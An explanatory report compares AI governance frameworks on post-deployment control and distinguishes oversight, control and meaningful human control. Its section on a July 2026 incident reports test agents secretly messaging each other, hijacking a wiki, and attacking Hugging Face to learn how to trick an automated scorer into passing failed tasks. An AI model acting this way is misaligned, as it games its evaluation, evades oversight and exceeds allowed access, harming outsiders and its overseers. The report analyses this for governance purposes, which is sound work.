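# Post-deployment control requirements in AI governance frameworks

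## The frameworks compared and what they bind

Post-deployment control of artificial intelligence covers how people, once an AI system is in use, monitor its performance, report accidents, override its outputs, repair it, take it off the market or switch it off. Governments, standards bodies and AI companies have published expectations for such control since 2019, and many of these texts contain some version of "monitor", "oversee" and "deactivate".

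Whether the frameworks require the same thing depends first on what kind of text each one is. A binding regulation and a voluntary guide may both recommend a way to stop a system, but an authority can enforce only the regulation.

### The instruments

The European Parliament and the Council adopted the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, in June 2024. It binds those who supply AI systems or general-purpose models in the Union and those who use AI systems there. Under Article 2, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it also applies to firms elsewhere if the output of their systems is used in the Union. The Act bans some practices, sets its heaviest duties for high-risk systems, and has a separate chapter for general-purpose models, the kind used in chatbots.

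A voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models accompanies that chapter. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Model providers may sign it to show how they meet their duties. The EU legislature described such codes as having "limited legal effect" in recital 41 of the 2026 amendment, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. Signing creates no presumption that a provider complies with the law.

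The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 as voluntary guidance for any organisation that designs, develops or uses AI. Its four functions are govern, map, measure and manage. NIST notes on the web edition of *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) that a revision is under way. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system. Companies adopt it voluntarily and can pay an accredited auditor to certify that they meet it.

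The OECD AI Principles are older and more general. The OECD's member governments adopted them in May 2019 and revised them in May 2024. The principles are addressed to those governments and to everyone involved in an AI system's life cycle. They carry political weight but are not legally binding.

In the United States, the White House budget office (OMB) sets the rules for the federal government's own use of AI. In April 2025, OMB addressed memorandum M-25-21 to the heads of all executive departments and agencies, including independent regulators. The memorandum created a single category of "high-impact AI", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) ties to possible effects on people's rights or safety. It binds agencies and affects companies only through what agencies buy. The memorandum appears to be current, because OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased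 AI Principles* (2025) still refers agencies to its requirements, and no later memorandum on the White House list through March 2026 has a title that suggests a replacement.

Two states regulate the developers of frontier models directly. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

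The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for generative AI services in July 2023. The measures bind anyone who offers such services to the public in mainland China. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025 under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance, is advisory. It lists risks and countermeasures but sets no penalties.

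The last group is the companies' own frontier safety policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Each company writes its own policy and can revise it. But California's SB 53 now requires the largest developers to publish such a framework and comply with it, and the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty from a developer that violates its own framework.

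| Instrument | Issued by, and when | Addressed to | Legal force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Parliament and Council, 2024; amended 2026 | Providers, deployers, importers, distributors | Binding; high-risk rules not yet applicable |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose models | European Commission, July 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models | Voluntary; a means of showing compliance |
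| NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | NIST, January 2023 | Any organisation | Voluntary; under revision |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC, December 2023 | Any organisation | Voluntary; certifiable |
| OECD AI Principles | OECD, 2019; revised 2024 | Governments and all AI actors | Not binding |
| OMB M-25-21 | OMB, April 2025 | US federal agencies | Binding on agencies |
| SB 53 | California, September 2025 | Developers of frontier models | Binding since 1 January 2026 |
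| RAISE Act | New York, December 2025 | Large developers of frontier models | Enacted; effective 1 January 2027 |
| Interim Measures for generative AI | Seven Chinese agencies, July 2023 | Providers of public generative AI services | Binding since 15 August 2023 |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Chinese expert bodies, September 2025 | Developers, service providers, users | Guidance |
| Frontier safety policies | Individual companies, from 2023 | The company itself | Voluntary, except where a law such as SB 53 requires compliance |

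Legislation can change the legal effect of a voluntary framework. Colorado's first AI statute let a company raise its compliance with the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001 as a defence, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026). The state repealed and replaced that statute in 2026.

### Provider and deployer, model and system

Suppose a hospital uses a triage tool that a software firm built on an AI company's language model. Under the EU AI Act, the AI company is the provider of a general-purpose model, the software firm is the provider of an AI system, and the hospital is the deployer, because it uses the system under its own authority.

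If the tool starts to rank heart-attack patients too low, a nurse can disregard a ranking, and the hospital can stop using the tool. The software firm can repair it for all its customers or recall it. The AI company can change or withdraw the model, but that would affect every other product built on it, including many that work well. Each of the four can do something the others can't, and the nurse, who sees the harm first, has the least power over its cause.

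Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, which the European Commission quotes in its *Frequently Asked Questions*, treats models as essential components that "do not constitute AI systems on their own". A model becomes part of a system once someone adds further components, such as a user interface. An order to stop a system may therefore leave the model running elsewhere.

One organisation can hold both roles. A company that puts its own brand on a chatbot is its provider even if another firm trained the model. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) makes this point about in-house tools. If the hospital had commissioned the triage tool and put it into service under its own name, it would have the provider's duties too.

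The labels for the parties involved differ between jurisdictions. SB 53 and the RAISE Act address the developer of the frontier model and place no duty on a hospital that uses the model. China's Interim Measures use "provider" for whoever offers the service to the public, so a firm that runs a chatbot on somebody else's model is also a provider. ISO/IEC 42001 has more roles, which Dhiman lists as AI provider, producer, customer, partner, subject and relevant authority.

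### A rule for a product and a standard for an organisation

The high-risk chapter of the AI Act is product-safety law. A provider must document a particular system, assess it against the legal requirements and declare that it conforms, much as the maker of a lift or a pacemaker does. For example, the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it while it runs, and an inspector can examine the system and find that it fails this requirement.

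ISO/IEC 42001 applies to the organisation, and its thirty-eight controls are grouped under nine objectives. Auditors check whether the organisation has assigned responsibilities, assessed its risks and reviewed its own performance. A certificate typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year. Auditors do not certify that any one product is safe to sell, so a certified firm can still release a system with no working means of stopping it. Certification is also not needed to meet any of the Act's requirements.

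Compliance teams commonly work from "crosswalks", tables that match clauses of one framework to articles of another. Dhiman argues that such tables make the instruments look interchangeable when they differ in legal status, in what they govern and in how they define risk. The AI Act classifies a system as high-risk mostly by whether its intended purpose appears on a list, whereas the NIST framework has the organisation measure risk repeatedly and in context. Dhiman relies on reading the documents and has no field study, but reading them is the right way to test a claim about what they bind. A shared control library may still save a company work, but it does not make a certificate equivalent to legal conformity.

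Of the remaining instruments, M-25-21 governs an agency's use of AI for a given purpose, and SB 53 governs a developer's conduct, including whether it follows its published framework.

### The state of EU law

An EU regulation "enters into force" when it becomes law and "applies" when authorities can enforce it, which may be years later. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with a general application date of 2 August 2026. The EU legislature amended it through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (the Digital Omnibus on AI), which was published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July.

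The amendment moved the high-risk rules to two new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems on the list in Annex III, such as those used in hiring, education or law enforcement (previously 2 August 2026)
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, listed in Annex I, such as medical devices and toys (previously 2 August 2027).

The reasons given in Recital 40 are that the technical standards and the national authorities were late. The Commission had wanted the start to depend on a later decision that the standards were ready. Parliament and Council refused and set fixed dates (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026).

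Articles 72 and 73 are central to post-deployment control. Article 72 covers monitoring by providers after a system reaches the market, and Article 73 covers the reporting of serious incidents. The amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* delays only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, which has no special date, so they legally apply from the general date of 2 August 2026.

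Articles 72 and 73 probably have no practical effect yet. Both concern high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in the delayed Section 1. Article 72 also has providers check continuing compliance with the requirements of Section 2, which do not apply yet either. No provision states this consequence, but it can be inferred from the structure of the Act, and several official sources support it. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* limits enforcement from August 2026 to general-purpose models, prohibitions, transparency and AI literacy. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans is not due until 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk date. For machinery, which the amendment moved largely out of the Act, recital 42 has the Commission add equivalents of Articles 72 and 73 to the machinery rules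 by 2 August 2028, expressly to match the high-risk timetable.

Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a tracker of digital regulation, gives a contrary reading. It lists both articles as applicable since 2 August 2026 to AI in products under Section A of Annex I, and describes this as bringing the duties forward. The wording gives this reading some support. The original Article 113 set August 2027 for the classification of such products "and the corresponding obligations in this Regulation", a phrase broad enough to include monitoring and reporting, and the new text drops that phrase. Read literally, the amendment makes these two duties apply a year earlier, even though it was meant to give manufacturers more time. That result is hard to reconcile with the recitals, and the dormant reading is the better one, but a maker of AI for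 medical devices cannot treat the point as settled until the Commission or a court addresses it.

Systems already on sale have a further exemption. According to the law firm Cooley, if a provider lawfully places one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the new duties do not apply to other units of the same type and model as long as the design stays materially unchanged. A hiring tool first sold in November 2027 could therefore remain in use for years outside the high-risk regime. The exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

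The obligations for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them, including with fines, since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Providers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must also report serious incidents under Article 55(1)(c). Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* distinguishes this duty from the one in Article 73. So in December 2026 the company that trained the model behind the triage tool may already have to report to the Commission, while the firm that sells the tool probably has no reporting duty under the Act.

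### Six questions for comparing the requirements

Two provisions can both lead to a system being switched off but otherwise have little in common. Article 14 of the AI Act calls for a product feature, a "stop" button or something similar, that lets an operator halt a high-risk system in a safe state at any moment. OMB's M-25-21 gave agencies until April 2026 to bring each high-impact system into compliance or shut it down, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. That deadline concerns a management decision, and an agency could meet it by cancelling a contract. Six questions bring out such differences.

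1. **Who must be able to act?** It may be the person at the screen, the deployer, the provider or a public authority. An ability that the provider holds is of little use to a nurse at three in the morning.
2. **On what object?** A single output, a system, a model and an agency's use of AI for one purpose are all possible objects, and stopping one may leave the others running.
3. **On what trigger?** Article 14 leaves the moment to human judgment. The OMB rule has a date and a test of compliance. Without a trigger, a power to act never becomes a duty.
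4. **By what act?** Overriding an output, correcting a fault, withdrawing a product and shutting down a model differ in cost and in how easily anyone can undo them.
5. **How fast?** Some texts count in days. Others use words such as "immediately", or set no time at all.
6. **Who checks?** For M-25-21 it is first of all the agency's own Chief AI Officer, for ISO/IEC 42001 an auditor whom the company pays, and for a company's safety policy often the company itself. Under the AI Act the task falls to national market surveillance authorities or, for systems built on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group, mostly to the Commission's AI Office. Several member states had still not appointed their authorities when the Future of Privacy Forum reviewed progress in summer 2026.

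## Oversight, control and controllability

Most of the frameworks call for human oversight or human control of AI systems, but few define either term. Suppose a hospital's AI triage tool produces 400 scores an hour, and one nurse can override any of them. If she does nothing else, she has nine seconds for each score. Whether the tool is under human control depends on how the hospital or its regulator defines control.

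### Prevention and review

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, argue that regulators use "oversight" and "control" loosely, for example in the EU AI Act, the NIST framework and the OECD principles, and so risk putting vague duties into law. They distinguish the terms by timing and level. Control is operational and takes place before or during operation (ex ante or in real time), through measures such as a programmed dose limit or a person who approves each decision. Oversight takes place afterwards (ex post) or at the level of policy and governance, and includes log reviews, appeals and liability for harm. Control is meant to prevent failures, while oversight is used to find them, repair them or give managers a reason to avoid the next one.

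Oversight can also aim to prevent harm, but then it requires control. An alarm that flags a run of unusually low scores helps patients only if somebody can change the scores or stop the tool. A law that requires preventive oversight therefore also requires control, even if it does not mention it.

Manheim and Homewood also describe "active oversight", in which a person watches a system in real time and steps in, but this looks like control by their own test of timing. Their distinction between oversight and control is clear for a programmed limit or an accident report, but much less clear for a nurse monitoring a system on a screen.

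Control requires either limits that designers can specify in advance or a person who can judge the situation as it unfolds. A car's fuel injection runs too fast for anyone to supervise, but engineers understand it well enough to build limits into it. Oversight requires someone who can detect failures, and if the aim is repair, the harm must be reversible. Banks, for example, detect some fraud only after it happens and then reverse the transaction.

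Some situations meet neither set of prerequisites. Manheim and Homewood doubt that any existing method suffices in cases such as these:

- **Systems whose effects nobody understands in time.** When a language model changes the code of a complex program, engineers can run tests, but live review means little because even the program's own developers often can't foresee the effects.
- **General autonomous systems in safety-critical settings.** Designers can't write limits for an open-ended range of action, and a review after the event comes too late if people have died.
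- **Frontier systems with unknown risks.** A developer can't design supervision for a risk that nobody has identified.

A developer that publishes open weights usually has no oversight of what others do with the model, and users can remove its controls by further training. Manheim and Homewood accept that such a release may still be reasonable, but they want the developer to justify it. They also accept that some uses, such as a text-adventure game, may need no supervision. Their paper is a conceptual review of what supervision depends on and does not measure how often it fails.

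### Controllability as a property of the system

Engineers ask a narrower question: can anyone intervene at all? ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a voluntary technical specification numbered TS 8200, treats controllability as whatever in a system lets a controller intervene in how it works. The controller may be an authorised person or another external agent, including a second machine. A system is controllable if it meets two conditions:

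1. It can show its state to the controller well enough for the controller to control it.
2. It can accept and carry out the controller's instructions, and these change its state.

A "state" is a recognisable stage of operation. The triage tool might score patients in one state, be paused in another and leave staff to rank patients by hand in a third. ISO/IEC recommend that each state be meaningful for the work, observable by qualified people and long enough for them to test it and act on it. A "transition" is a change of state, which may follow from a preset condition or an intervention.

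A state is safe if it has no unwanted consequences and does not lead to them or to a loss of control. Uncertain states count as unsafe. A system in an unsafe state that can't receive or execute instructions is in an "out of control state". For example, a triage tool that kept ranking patients after losing its link to the nurse's screen would be in that state, at least while nobody could tell whether the rankings were sound.

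ISO/IEC treat transfer of control separately from the use of control. A system has "control points", such as switches or software functions, and in a transfer one controller releases a set of them and another takes them over. At a change of shift, for example, the incoming nurse takes over the override function before she uses it to change any scores. If her colleague logs off too early, nobody holds the function for a few minutes. Designers therefore have to plan for uncertainty during the handover and for the time and other resources it requires.

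The specification describes controllability as a "technical prerequisite of human oversight". It does not specify who should be in charge, so a system can be fully controllable even when no one is overseeing it.

### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where it won wide support before anyone had worked out what it required. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives it a philosophical basis, drawing on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. In that theory, a person has the relevant control over an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. The paper extends "process" to include machines and derives two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

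The first is **tracking**, which requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. If those facts or reasons had been different, its behaviour would have changed to match. Correct results are not enough to show this. For example, one image classifier distinguished wolves from huskies without error, but only because most of the wolves in its photographs stood in snow, so it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf.

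The second is **tracing**. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be able to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may justly hold them to account for those effects. For example, a weapon's programmers may know its limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept the responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The weapon is then outside meaningful human control, because no one person understands both its limits and their own responsibility for its effects.

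On this account, a human in the loop does not guarantee control, because that person may lack the information or the options to do more than press a button by reflex. The operator does not always have to be at the scene, since a person far away can control a system that reliably acts on that person's reasons. Designers can help by simplifying the system's surroundings, such as by adding separate lanes for self-driving cars.

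It is hard to test whether a system meets these conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open whose reasons count and how reliably a system must respond to them, and they acknowledge that people who accept the tracking condition may still disagree about whether a system meets it. Later work has tried to make meaningful human control easier to apply. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) tries to resolve an ambiguity in the idea, and *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio) works out the tracking condition for cars that switch between human and automated driving. Meaningful human control also does not guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack is in control of the weapon and therefore culpable.

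### The nurse with 400 scores an hour

Under TS 8200 the triage tool is controllable because it displays its scores and accepts the nurse's overrides. The definition concerns what the system permits, and the controller need not be one nurse. Ten nurses could use the same interface without difficulty. One could still object that a screen with a new score every nine seconds doesn't show the tool's state well enough for one nurse to control it, and the recommendation that states last long enough for people to act on them gives this objection some support.

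Manheim and Homewood would probably not accept the nurse's override as effective control. They warn that a human in the loop can be a "veneer" over an automated process, and they count it as a failure when harm arrives faster than a person can understand and react. They offer a simple metric that multiplies coverage, detection and remediation. If the nurse properly examines one score in ten, recognises half of the errors among those and corrects every error she recognises, the result is 0.1 × 0.5 × 1, or 5 per cent, so 95 of every 100 wrong scores would stand. The hospital could still have oversight through a weekly comparison of scores with final diagnoses. This works at any volume and could reveal that the tool ranks heart-attack patients too low, though not in time to help the first of them.

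The override button does very little to establish meaningful human control. The tool must track medical urgency, and it fails to do so if it has learned to score patients by how fluently they describe their symptoms. The nurse has no time to correct those scores. She also fails to satisfy the tracing condition if she answers for the scores without knowing where the tool is weak. A head of emergency medicine might satisfy it after studying the tool's errors, restricting it to minor complaints and accepting responsibility for the results.

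Small changes to the case separate the definitions further.

| Case | Controllable (ISO/IEC) | Under control (Manheim and Homewood) | Under meaningful human control (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 scores an hour, nurse can override | Yes | Only on paper | The override does not show it |
| 10 scores an hour, same nurse | Yes | Yes, if she can recognise errors | Only if the tool tracks urgency and someone understands and answers for it |
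| No override, but a fixed rule sends all chest pain to a doctor | Only if someone can still pause or change the tool | Yes, for that risk | Possibly, on the same two conditions |

A hospital that reports only that "a clinician can override every score" has shown that the tool is controllable, but not that anyone oversees or controls it.

### How the frameworks use the words

Human oversight in the AI Act mainly means that a person can monitor a high-risk system and intervene while it runs. Manheim and Homewood would call most of this control. They criticize the Act for leaving the details to the Code of Practice, which doesn't supply them. This criticism is partly misplaced, because the Code covers general-purpose models and Article 14 covers high-risk systems. However, they are right that the Act leaves much of the definition to standards bodies.

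DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards institute's edition of a draft European standard, groups oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. The draft thus counts measures on both sides of Manheim and Homewood's distinction as oversight. It also has clauses on reaction time, overload and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, all of which are relevant to the nurse's position. DIN set the public enquiry to close on 7 October 2026, and providers can't yet rely on the draft as proof of compliance.

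The NIST framework is mostly about governance. NIST's comparison of it with ISO/IEC 42001 includes an item on ongoing monitoring and periodic review, but the review covers the organisation's risk management process and its outcomes. Another item is on procedures for decommissioning systems safely. Manheim and Homewood would class both items as oversight. The framework also calls for mechanisms to disengage or deactivate systems, which is control in their sense.

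**ISO/IEC 42001** defines control most broadly, as any measure that maintains or modifies risk, including policies and practices (ISO/IEC, 2023). A training course for nurses would qualify, and so would the override, whether or not anyone has time to use it. According to a note to the definition, controls may not always have the intended effect. The standard defines monitoring as determining the status of a system, process or activity. Its list of terms has no entry for human oversight, though it also adopts terms from ISO/IEC 22989.

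The same ISO/IEC subcommittee prepared 42001 and TS 8200, but "control" means a risk measure in 42001 and an intervention in a running system in TS 8200. A draft ISO/IEC companion standard, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), treats human control and monitoring as parts of "human oversight", whereas Manheim and Homewood treat control and oversight as separate categories.

### Agents that run for hours

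An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as running code or sending messages, with little human input between them. Suppose an agent orders a hospital's supplies overnight and a manager reads its log while it runs. She exercises oversight when she reviews orders the agent has already placed, and control if she blocks orders it is about to place. The longer the agent runs, the more often one person does both at once, and the less useful the distinction seems.

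Manheim and Homewood concede part of this, writing that the distinction blurs when a person sometimes watches and sometimes decides. In their factory example, a quality inspector checks the output of an automated line. The inspection is oversight if the line and the inspector are separate systems, but a control within the system if they form one. Manheim and Homewood leave that choice to management, which makes the distinction awkward as a legal test because a company could pick whichever label suits it.

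It is better to apply the terms "control" and "oversight" to a particular harm, and to test whether the supervisor can act before that harm occurs. Manheim and Homewood's template for documenting supervision supports this approach, since it covers which risk each measure addresses, when the measure operates and how it can fail. Under this test, the manager's review is control over a wrong order that is still in the queue, but oversight of one that left at midnight. The test is no harder to apply to a long run. Designers can also build in pauses, for instance before every payment, so that the manager can inspect the system's state and has time to respond.

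This answer works less well when harm builds up gradually or goes unrecognised. An agent that edits a large codebase overnight may introduce a fault that surfaces weeks later, and a manager who approved every edit as it appeared would have had very little control.

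## When deployment begins and when control ends

Most post-deployment control duties start when a system is legally deployed, but legislators have defined that moment differently. For example, a software firm might run a triage tool on old patient files a month before a hospital's nurses start reading its scores. Whether the tool has been deployed at that point depends on the statute. Legislators have said much less about what a provider still owes once it has published a model for anyone to download.

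### Where each framework starts

The AI Act (European Union, 2024) defines two starting points for deployment. Placing a system or model on the market means making it available in the Union for the first time. Putting a system into service means supplying it to a deployer for first use, or starting to use it oneself, for its intended purpose.

For general-purpose models, only placing on the market counts, whether or not the company charges for access. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give examples such as a download, a cloud service and a chatbot on a website. Under the guidelines, a company also places a model on the market if it uses the model internally in processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the Union. On this reading, an AI company that used an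 unreleased model to screen job applicants in Dublin would have placed it on the market.

A company could contest that reading. The Act defines making a model available as its "supply" for distribution or use, and a company that runs a model on its own servers arguably doesn't supply it to anyone. The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a system or model is placed on the market or put into service. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. According to the definition on artificialintelligenceact.eu, such a trial does not count as placing the system on the market if it meets the conditions of Article 57 or 60.

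Duties under the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) begin at different points. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a frontier model, which means making it available to a third party. But the law defines catastrophic risk to include risk from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so a large developer's published safety framework must also cover internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight mechanisms (DLA Piper, 2025). The developer must review its safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house, according to Wilson Sonsini. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its risk assessments for internal use, according to Plural Policy.

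The EU Code of Practice also applies before release. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories should release a model only once they find its systemic risks acceptable, and they commit to managing those risks throughout its lifecycle. The Commission counts the lifecycle from the start of the large pre-training run, the main round of training that gives a model its general abilities. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), a count of the arithmetic used in training, so it may have to do so before training starts.

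The Code thus covers internal use of a model intended for the market. A developer's obligations for a model it never intends to release are less clear. The Commission had said it would clarify how the obligations apply during development, but Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) found no significant explanation in the final guidelines.

A developer's tests fall outside both M-25-21, which covers federal agencies' own use of AI, and China's Interim Measures, which cover services to the public.

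### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of AI agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Faults in the test made some of the tasks impossible.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 of these agents communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Their main motive appeared to be learning how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it into passing failed tasks. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face instead concluded the agents were seeking the test answers. Wijk and colleagues had better evidence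 on motive because they could read the agents' reasoning.

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, so many that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI also set the scope and left out the effectiveness of its safeguards, so the investigation is good evidence of what the agents under investigation did but not of how well OpenAI had prepared.

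The agents caused real but limited harm to outsiders. They accessed five customer datasets, and Hugging Face found no effect on other customer-facing models or data. OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

In his summary of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) attributes the attack primarily to an internal model that OpenAI had never released, and roughly 5 per cent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol.

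### Which frameworks covered it

Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack probably falls outside the AI Act's reporting rules. Article 2(8) exempts testing before release, and the duty to report serious incidents applies to models on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model supports him because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The escape also can't easily count as real-world testing, because OpenAI had not planned a trial outside the laboratory.

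Küsters is probably right about a model that stays entirely internal, but the answer could change in two cases. First, if OpenAI had placed GPT-5.6 Sol on the EU market by July, its duties for that model already applied, and even a small share of the activity could amount to a serious incident. Second, the Commission's guidelines treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, so if the internal model came from the same run as a released one, the Commission could treat it as already on the market. OpenAI could reply that the exemption for testing would then mean very little, since companies constantly test new versions of old models.

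In a separate incident, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it for two months to pass messages. The company later filed an incident report with the Commission, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said which obligation the report was meant to satisfy, so the filing does not show that the Act covers unreleased models.

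SB 53 fits the July attack better. Its rules on internal use required OpenAI to have a framework for the risk that a model would evade oversight, even if the company never sold the model. The attack is therefore relevant to whether OpenAI's framework was adequate and whether the company followed it. However, the law covers risks of more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, and nobody has reported harm on that scale. Legislators also narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. As a result, a developer can be required to prepare for an event that it doesn't have to report.

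California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, neither of which requires a model to have been deployed. He alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents of lost control during testing but disclosed only 27, and he wants the court to order changes to the company's practices. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The court has yet to decide whether such claims can succeed, but they show how general law may apply where AI statutes do not.

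| Framework | When its duties start | Did it cover the July attack? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for models | Placing on the EU market | Probably not for the internal model; possibly for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| EU Code of Practice | During development of a model headed for the market | Unclear; depends on OpenAI's plans for the model |
| SB 53 | Internal use, for the safety framework; release, for the transparency report | Yes, for the framework |
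| OMB M-25-21 | Use by a federal agency | No |
| China's Interim Measures | Service to the public in mainland China | No |
| California's general law on unfair competition and nuisance | At any stage | The court has yet to decide |

Starting duties when a product reaches the market makes sense if it can hurt few people before then, but less sense for an agent that can reach other companies' computers during a test. Küsters compares such testing with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as on certified services, and he asks the Commission to say how companies should report incidents from pre-market testing. The comparison is a good one, and by the same logic legislators could keep the exemption for ordinary research but apply a few duties as soon as a test harms someone outside the company. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill, also has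 an exclusion for testing.

### After a provider publishes the weights

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch how customers use it, block some of them, change the model or switch it off. Once it publishes the weights, it loses these powers over copies that others run. It can take the weights off a hosting site, which stops new downloads from there, and offer a safer version. But it can't make anyone delete the old version, and it may not know who has it.

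Under the AI Act, open-source providers don't have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, supply documentation to firms that build on the model or, if they are based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. To qualify, a provider must publish the weights, with information on the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it free of charge. A licence for non-commercial use only does not qualify. The Commission accepts proportionate safety restrictions in a licence, but these give the provider only a legal claim against a user it can identify.

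This relief does not apply to models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that their providers must meet every obligation even if they publish the weights. The guidelines require these providers to assess and mitigate risk throughout the model's lifecycle, including while others are using it. A provider can still test what users could do with the weights, follow public reports of misuse and publish warnings, but none of these steps changes the copies on other people's computers.

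The Code of Practice partly reflects this limit, because it requires signatories to protect a model's weights from theft only until they publish or securely delete them. Control over an open model therefore depends almost entirely on the decision to release it. The Code lets each provider decide how much risk is acceptable, but requires the provider to set the criteria in advance so that it cannot easily relax them when a launch is near.

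US proposals mainly target the organisations that use open models. In September 2026 Congress advanced a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint report by their chairmen on Chinese open-weight models in American business. It recommends an American alternative and better knowledge of which models organisations run. Neither proposal would give anyone the means to recall a copy of a model.

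The chairmen warn that removing these models later would take years and cost billions of dollars. They base this on what happened with equipment from the telecoms firms Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned in 2012 that the equipment threatened American networks, but carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Years later, Congress had to pay to replace it.

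The chairmen's estimate is an analogy and is probably too pessimistic about the replacement work itself. Carriers had to remove physical equipment, whereas a company that reaches a model through a standard interface may be able to switch to another in days. Switching takes longer if the company has trained the model further on its own data or built its products around the model's particular behavior. The chairmen's finding that much of the use is hard to track is a better reason to expect delay. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor, briefed the investigators on how they had integrated such models, but a smaller firm may not know that a tool it bought contains one.

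The same chairmen accept that companies have good reasons to choose open models, citing competitive capabilities, lower costs and greater customisation in the letter quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026). According to the AI Act's recitals, open release can also support research, innovation and economic growth, and it makes a model more transparent.

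Open release can also give a deployer more control. A hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own computers can keep patient data in the building, test the model as thoroughly as it likes and stop it at any time. The developer can't withdraw the model or change it without warning. Outside researchers can examine the same weights and find faults that the developer missed.

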